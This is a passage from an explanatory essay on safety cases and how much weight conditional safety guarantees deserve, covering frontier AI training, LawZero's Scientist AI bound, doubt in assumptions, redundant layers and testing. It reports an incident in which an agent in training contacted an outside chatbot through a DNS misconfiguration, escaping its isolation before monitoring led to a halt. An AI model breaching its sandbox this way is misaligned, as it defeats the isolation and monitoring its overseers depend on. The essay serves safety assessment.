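Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are now working towards safety cases too, but a template like the drone's is harder for them to fill in, starting with the first row. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The owner of such an application can't say which version the evidence is about, and a theorem about one version gives no guarantee for the next. The paper's own templates and patterns are mostly for situations without a theorem, such as when a system has no agreed correct answers and is judged by comparison with what it replaces.

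OpenAI's documents focus mainly on evidence from tests and operations. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at the research, staff-use and release stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short, which is effectively a withdrawal condition.

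OpenAI relies on several layers of protection at each stage. During training, these are mainly isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Isolation is an assumption that needs a monitor. On September 20, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent blocking layers.

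OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is valuable, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before the order is given. In the September incident, nearly all of the delay came between detection and the work stopping. OpenAI has since made the shutdown automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A safety case should therefore give the time from the first violation to the halt, and its evidence should include drills in which the isolation is actually broken.

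Critics doubt that such cases can be good enough to decide whether a company may proceed. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects companies to rely on unprincipled judgements instead and carry on with a stamp of approval. The two failures of isolation within three months support his doubts about the evidence. A template can't remove the commercial pressure he describes, but an empty evidence column makes an unsupported assumption harder to overlook than it would be in the middle of a long narrative.

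The clearest example of a frontier safety case that does rest on a formal guarantee is the draft for Scientist AI, the honest predictor that LawZero is developing. Bengio and 15 co-authors call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They want to show that training is unlikely to produce one. To do so, they sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data. Their theorem is

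P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. The bound on risk, C_bad × R_shell, follows almost immediately from these definitions, so nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small. For example, if at most one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000, the risk is at most one in a billion. If training can multiply it by 10 billion, the limit is 1%.

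The draft is unusually open about this, and lists four ingredients of the argument:

- Training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors in any band (C_bad is small).
- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band to begin with (R_shell is small).
- Training never rewards a predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers, and the surrounding software makes decisions only by explicit, audited criteria.
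- Nobody has skewed the prior or the data to steer the predictor towards harm.

The last two are largely rules that developers can follow and auditors can check, but the first two are facts about neural networks and their training, which developers can't decide. Bengio and his co-authors argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random predictors hardly ever make and nothing in training would favour. This is plausible for elaborate deception, but the theorem doesn't cover harm from a single honest mistake. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

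The draft is also a safety case for a design. It sets requirements for the step that separates facts from what people have merely claimed, but gives no complete algorithm for it, so a developer couldn't yet fill in the row for system and version. It does not cover deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, larger agents built on the predictor, or interactions among several predictors.

Realizability also remains a concern. The theorem measures harm using the ideal reasoner's probabilities, which come from the prior and the available data, rather than the true probabilities. If that reasoner overlooks a hazard, a predictor that agrees with it perfectly still counts as safe. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the ideal reasoner recognises the relevant hazards. A safety case for a working system would need a separate claim that it does, with its own evidence.

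## How much weight a conditional guarantee deserves

The drone team has two open defeaters, so it can't quote its 1% figure at all. More often, a reviewer finds the evidence for an assumption fairly good but not conclusive, and has to decide how much weight to give the theorem.

### Adding doubt to the bound

Either every assumption in A is true or at least one is false, so

P(harm) = P(A) · P(harm given A) + P(not A) · P(harm given not A).

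The theorem limits the chance of harm given A to δ. If p is the chance of harm when A is false, then

**P(harm) ≤ P(A)·δ + P(not A)·p.**

Here δ and p are probabilities of events during operation, while P(A) is a reviewer's degree of belief in A, which is already either true or false.

Suppose δ is 1% and the reviewer is 90% confident in A. One measured value for p is 13.4%, the share of SafeOpt runs that were unsafe on the worst test function when the norm bound was too low. With that value, the limit on harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.134 = 0.022, or 2.2%. A reviewer who knows nothing about p has to set it to 1, which raises the limit to 10.9%.

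| Confidence in A | δ = 1%, p = 13.4% | δ = 1%, p = 100% | δ = one in a million, p = 13.4% | δ = one in a million, p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.13% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.013% | 0.10% |

When p is 1 and confidence in A is 90%, making δ ten thousand times smaller only lowers the limit from 10.9% to 10.0%. Raising confidence in A to 99% with δ unchanged lowers it to 2.0%. A 1% doubt about A adds as much risk as a δ of 1% if p is 1, but it takes a 7% doubt to add that much if p is 13.4%.

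A worse function or a worse guess at the norm could raise p above 13.4%. Setting p to the average over all the test functions, 0.86%, would bring the limit to just under 1%, as if doubt about A didn't matter, but a single machine may be much worse than average. Developers can lower p by design, for example with a net around the drone, which limits harm whether or not the norm bound is right.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that an estimate of a catastrophe's probability should account for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's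 figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Retraction rates give a rough indication of how often scientific arguments are flawed. One statistical model of the biomedical literature suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety analysis for a particle collider put the annual risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion, but the argument took about 30 steps. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. A later analysis found a real gap in the collider's safety case after the machine had been running for five years.

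Ord and colleagues separate an argument's background theory, its model of the situation and its calculations. Having a computer check the proof of a safety theorem removes nearly all doubt about the calculations, and the wrong formula in the SPICE paper shows that this is worth doing. But it does not reduce doubt about the model of the situation, where most of the doubt about realizability lies.

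A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen in general, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative value is higher. This reply is weaker for the guarantees discussed here because, with a δ of 1%, p can easily be smaller than δ, as the 0.86% average shows. A reviewer therefore needs some evidence about p before concluding that doubt raises the estimated risk.

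The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a regulator will accept at most 2%. With a δ of 1% and 90% confidence in A, p must be no more than 11%, which SafeOpt's 13.4% would narrowly exceed. A reviewer can then ask whether anyone has shown that p is within this limit, which is easier than estimating p from scratch.

A is usually a list of assumptions, and confidence in the whole list is lower than in any item on it. The drone's theorem needs six assumptions. If the reviewer is 95% confident in each, confidence in all six is 74% if they are independent, and otherwise could be as low as 70%, which is 100% minus six doubts of 5%. To reach 90% without assuming independence, the average doubt per assumption has to be below 1.7%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend adding doubts throughout a safety case, because the sum ignores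 the structure of the argument, such as claims that support each other. Adding doubts is still appropriate for the assumptions of a single theorem, because the proof needs all of them.

### When the reviewer knows that an assumption is false

If A is certainly false, P(A) is zero and the formula reduces to P(harm) ≤ p. This limit doesn't include δ, so the theorem contributes nothing to it.

Many theorems assume an exact equality that no real machine satisfies. No car follows its equations of motion exactly, so it makes no sense to be 90% confident that it does. Ord and colleagues instead ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the purpose requires. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is false but adequate for many purposes.

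In a safety case, "adequate" has to mean something that a proof can use. That takes some work:

1. Write down how A fails, including the size and direction of the error and the conditions in which it occurs.
2. Find each step of the proof that uses A, and work out what that step needs.
3. Look for a condition A′ that supplies what the step needs and doesn't conflict with the known facts.
4. Derive the bound again from A′. This usually gives a new violation probability, δ′, or requires a change to the system, such as a wider margin.
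5. Put the confidence in A′, and use P(A′)·δ′ + P(not A′)·p as the limit, with p now the chance of harm when A′ is false.

The pedestrian forecasts in the section on conformal prediction use a disc of radius 1.4 metres that should contain 90% of pedestrians. The pavements are now icy, so the new errors are not exchangeable with the old ones. But the guarantee only requires the disc to be too small at most 10% of the time. Let A′ be the condition that ice at most doubles each pedestrian's forecast error from what it would have been on a dry pavement, and that those dry errors are still exchangeable with the calibration errors. A dry error is within 1.4 metres with probability at least 90%, so the error on ice is within 2.8 metres with at least that probability. A disc of radius 2.8 metres therefore has a δ′ of 10%. If the reviewer is 95% confident in A′ and sets p to 1, the limit on misses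 is 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. With the old disc, the miss rate in the conformal prediction example was 32%.

The pessimism condition for the car in a headwind came from the same kind of search. The replacement assumption A′ needs to be one that can be true when the original assumption A is false, and someone must be able to judge whether it holds. It doesn't have to be logically weaker than A. LoSBO, for example, replaces SafeOpt's norm bound with a hard limit on the noise. Fiedler and colleagues would restrict safety guarantees to assumptions that practitioners consider reliable and reasonable, and they leave that judgement to the user.

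People are most likely to fool themselves in the third step. If the largest increase anyone recorded on ice was a factor of 1.9, "at most double" is a guess about the maximum based on the same data that refuted the original assumption. A reviewer should ask for an independent reason, such as one based on the physics of slipping, or at least for data that wasn't used to choose the condition.

When the team finds no such condition, it should take the theorem out of the argument, because only p remains, and evidence about p has to come from tests or from barriers that work whether or not A is true. The method may still be worth using behind such a barrier, as SafeOpt is behind the drone's net, but the safety case should describe it as an engineering choice that seems to help. If the harm is irreversible and there are neither tests nor independent barriers, p stays at 1 and the reviewer should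 refuse approval.

### Layers that share an assumption

When a guarantee is in doubt, developers often add a second layer of protection. How much this helps depends on whether the layers rely on the same assumptions.

Suppose each of two layers has a δ of 1% and a 5% chance that its assumption is false, and that a layer certainly fails when its assumption is false. Each layer then fails with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 5.95%. If the failures are independent, both layers fail with probability 0.0595², or about 0.35%. If both layers rely on the same assumption, that probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01², or about 5.0%, which is about 14 times as high. Adding the second layer then lowers the probability of failure only from 5.95% to about 5.0%, and a third layer with the same assumption would leave it at about 5.0%.

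Partial sharing is nearly as bad. If one percentage point of each layer's doubt comes from an assumption they share and the rest is independent, both layers fail together about 1.2% of the time, mostly because of the shared assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby's report on AI assurance describes an architecture in which an AI system perceives the road and builds a model of its surroundings, which both the driving software and the safety checker use. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent for both. Separate sensors and separately trained networks help, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that the systems fail independently, because some scenes are hard for every system.

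Multiplying two systems' failure rates can underestimate how often both fail, even if they share no components, because both may fail in the same hard situations. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each system fails in a tenth of the hard situations and never in the others. Each then fails once in 1,000 situations, and multiplying the rates gives a joint rate of one in a million. Even if the systems fail independently within the hard situations, the actual joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

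A shared assumption can go unnoticed in the link between two layers. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 2005 incident in which an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. The selected computer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The choice of computer and the suppression of the alarm both relied on the same faulty criterion for computer health.

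A reviewer can find shared assumptions by listing every layer's assumptions side by side, along with those of whatever connects the layers, and marking any that appear more than once. The formula should then include each shared assumption only once, for the whole system.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a type of design in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. It came out of work on the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was only required to fail less than once per 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might believe it has no design faults.

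Suppose a system has a complex channel and a simple backup that is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail. The complex channel fails on a random demand with probability p_A, and the simple channel is imperfect with probability p_B. The cautious assumption is that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does, so the system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Given the two probabilities, the chance that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B. Multiplying failure probabilities in this way isn't justified for two channels that each fail occasionally, because they may fail on the same hard demands.

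An assessor doesn't know the two probabilities exactly, and bad news about one channel may reasonably shake belief in the other. If the complex channel fails in a test, for example, the developers may have misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubt into a number C and bound the failure probability by

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates when the shared causes are absent. With C at one in 100,000, P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the result is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. UK assessors have long had a similar practice, called a claim limit, of not accepting a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 whatever the calculation shows.

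When the assessor has only confidence levels, a related result lets them "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

A shield with a δ of zero can be treated as a possibly perfect channel, with P(not A) as its p_B, only if A is either always true or always false. Littlewood and Rushby warn against calling the properties a monitor checks "perfect", because they are internal models of an external reality and may fit some situations better than others. Suppose a guard assumes dry-road braking, 10% of drives are on wet roads, and the main controller fails on 1% of wet drives and never on dry ones. The controller then fails on 0.1% of drives. All of these failures happen on wet roads, where the guard doesn't work, so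 the guard prevents none of them and the joint failure rate is 0.1%, not the 0.01% obtained by multiplying 0.1% by 10%.

Learned components are poor candidates for the perfect channel. Bensalem and colleagues point out that failures of machine-learning models are too easy to find for anyone to believe that a model has none. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement to "quasi-perfect", meaning a failure rate too low to matter in practice. Current networks don't come near that either. The idea suits small guards with a short specification, provided that what the specification describes stays true when conditions such as the weather change.

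### What failure-free testing shows

Testing measures the chance of harm directly. If a system fails in one trial out of 1,000, the probability of 3,000 independent trials without a failure is 0.999^3000, just under 5%. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence. The trials also have an advantage over a proof because they test the whole system, including assumptions nobody thought to list.

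But the trials have to represent actual use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone has to draw them at random from the mix of situations the system will meet, reproduce those situations accurately, and judge correctly whether each trial succeeded. Nothing relevant may change over time, whether through a software update, an attacker or data that build up in memory. Long but haphazard use doesn't count. These conditions are close to exchangeability, so testing also depends on a version of A.

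Trials can also miss rare hazards. If a hazardous situation arises in one trial out of 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials never include it. The claim about the average rate still holds, but a new site where the situation is common would need a new test.

Testing alone is not a practical way to establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, with no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has roughly an even chance of lasting another n. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of about one per billion hours, and a billion hours is about 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

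### Combining tests with prior confidence

A proof and a set of tests can together support a stronger claim than either alone. To combine them by Bayes's rule, an assessor needs a prior for the failure rate, and few people can justify a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts of the prior that the assessor can defend. The assessor then finds the least favourable result among all priors that agree with those parts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives general solutions to this problem.

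Suppose a theorem has a δ of zero and the assessor is 90% confident in its assumptions. There is then a 90% chance that the system never fails, and a 10% chance that it fails at some unknown rate p. After n clean trials, the probability of a failure on the next trial is

0.1·p·(1 − p)^n / (0.9 + 0.1·(1 − p)^n).

Nobody knows p, so the assessor takes whichever value makes this largest.

| Clean trials | Worst-case chance of failure on the next trial |
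|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.039% |
| 1,000 | 0.0039% |
| 3,000 | 0.0013% |

Before any tests, the worst case is p = 1, as in the formula at the start of this section. After 3,000 clean trials, the worst case is a failure rate of about one in 2,900. A much higher rate would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would add little risk on the next trial. So we can use this worst-case rate for p, which was the hardest number to estimate. Doubt about A still matters, but only for faults rare enough that the tests could have missed them.

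The prior confidence matters as much. An assessor who initially considers all failure rates equally likely gets 0.033% after the same 3,000 trials, 25 times the figure in the table. An assessor who assumes the worst case and has no prior confidence gets 100%, because no amount of testing can rule out every unfavourable prior.

Committing to only part of a prior can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an assessor wants to be about 99% sure that software will handle the next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor commits only to what that prior implies about two failure-rate thresholds, one in a million and one in 10,000, it takes 46,861.

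In the 90% example, a single failure would also raise the worst case to 100%, because it proves that the system isn't perfect and the assessor has set no limit on how bad an imperfect system might be. To avoid this, the assessor also needs a justified belief that an imperfect system would probably fail rarely. Salako and Muhammad add that the results depend on the trials being independent, and cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant impact.

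Bloomfield and Rushby use the method to spread testing over a system's life. With 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. If all copies together run for 100,000 hours in the first year of service, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to begin, and each year without failure then supports a prediction for the next. Early users bear more risk than later ones, and the prediction relies on the future resembling the past. For an AI system whose model changes every few months, the process would have to restart with each new version unless someone showed why the old evidence still applies.

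### Whether to put numbers on assumptions at all

All of this needs a figure for P(A), and it's unclear where one would come from. At NASA, Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). The inventors had mostly supported their methods with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Small changes to such examples produced implausible answers from nine of the twelve methods. Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice, and warned that a calculation can look rigorous enough to make decision-makers trust nonsense.

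The Challenger disaster illustrates the danger. Engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold but couldn't quantify the risk convincingly, and managers relied on quantitative estimates that made it look small.

Bloomfield and Rushby's paper on confidence also mentions Challenger, but alongside the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the words "fair chance" differently and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Verbal estimates are no safer than numerical ones if people don't know what they mean. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and look for defeaters. Only then do they estimate probabilities, mainly to see where the doubt is concentrated and where more evidence would be worth gathering. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't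 apply to this method. That is encouraging, but it isn't the controlled experiment or historical study that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the more basic reply that rough, disputed expert estimates are unavoidable when people must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Anyone who approves a system based on a theorem has in effect judged that P(not A)·p is small enough. Leaving out the number doesn't avoid that judgement, and makes it harder for others to challenge.

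Graydon and Holloway's objection seems right about any single figure meant to sum up a safety case. It has less force against the formula in this section, which is ordinary probability theory and needs no special method for weighing evidence. The weak point is the inputs, for which a reviewer can use ranges. Suppose δ is 1%, experts put P(A) between 80% and 95%, and p could be anything from 13.4% to 100%. The limit on harm then lies between 1.6% and 21%. If the system has to stay below 1%, the guarantee is inadequate throughout these ranges, and the experts don't need to settle their disagreement. The same is true if 25% is tolerable, as it might be for a cheap drone behind a net, because the guarantee is then adequate throughout. At 5% the answer depends on who is right, and the team should look for better evidence about A or a way to lower p before anyone works on reducing δ.
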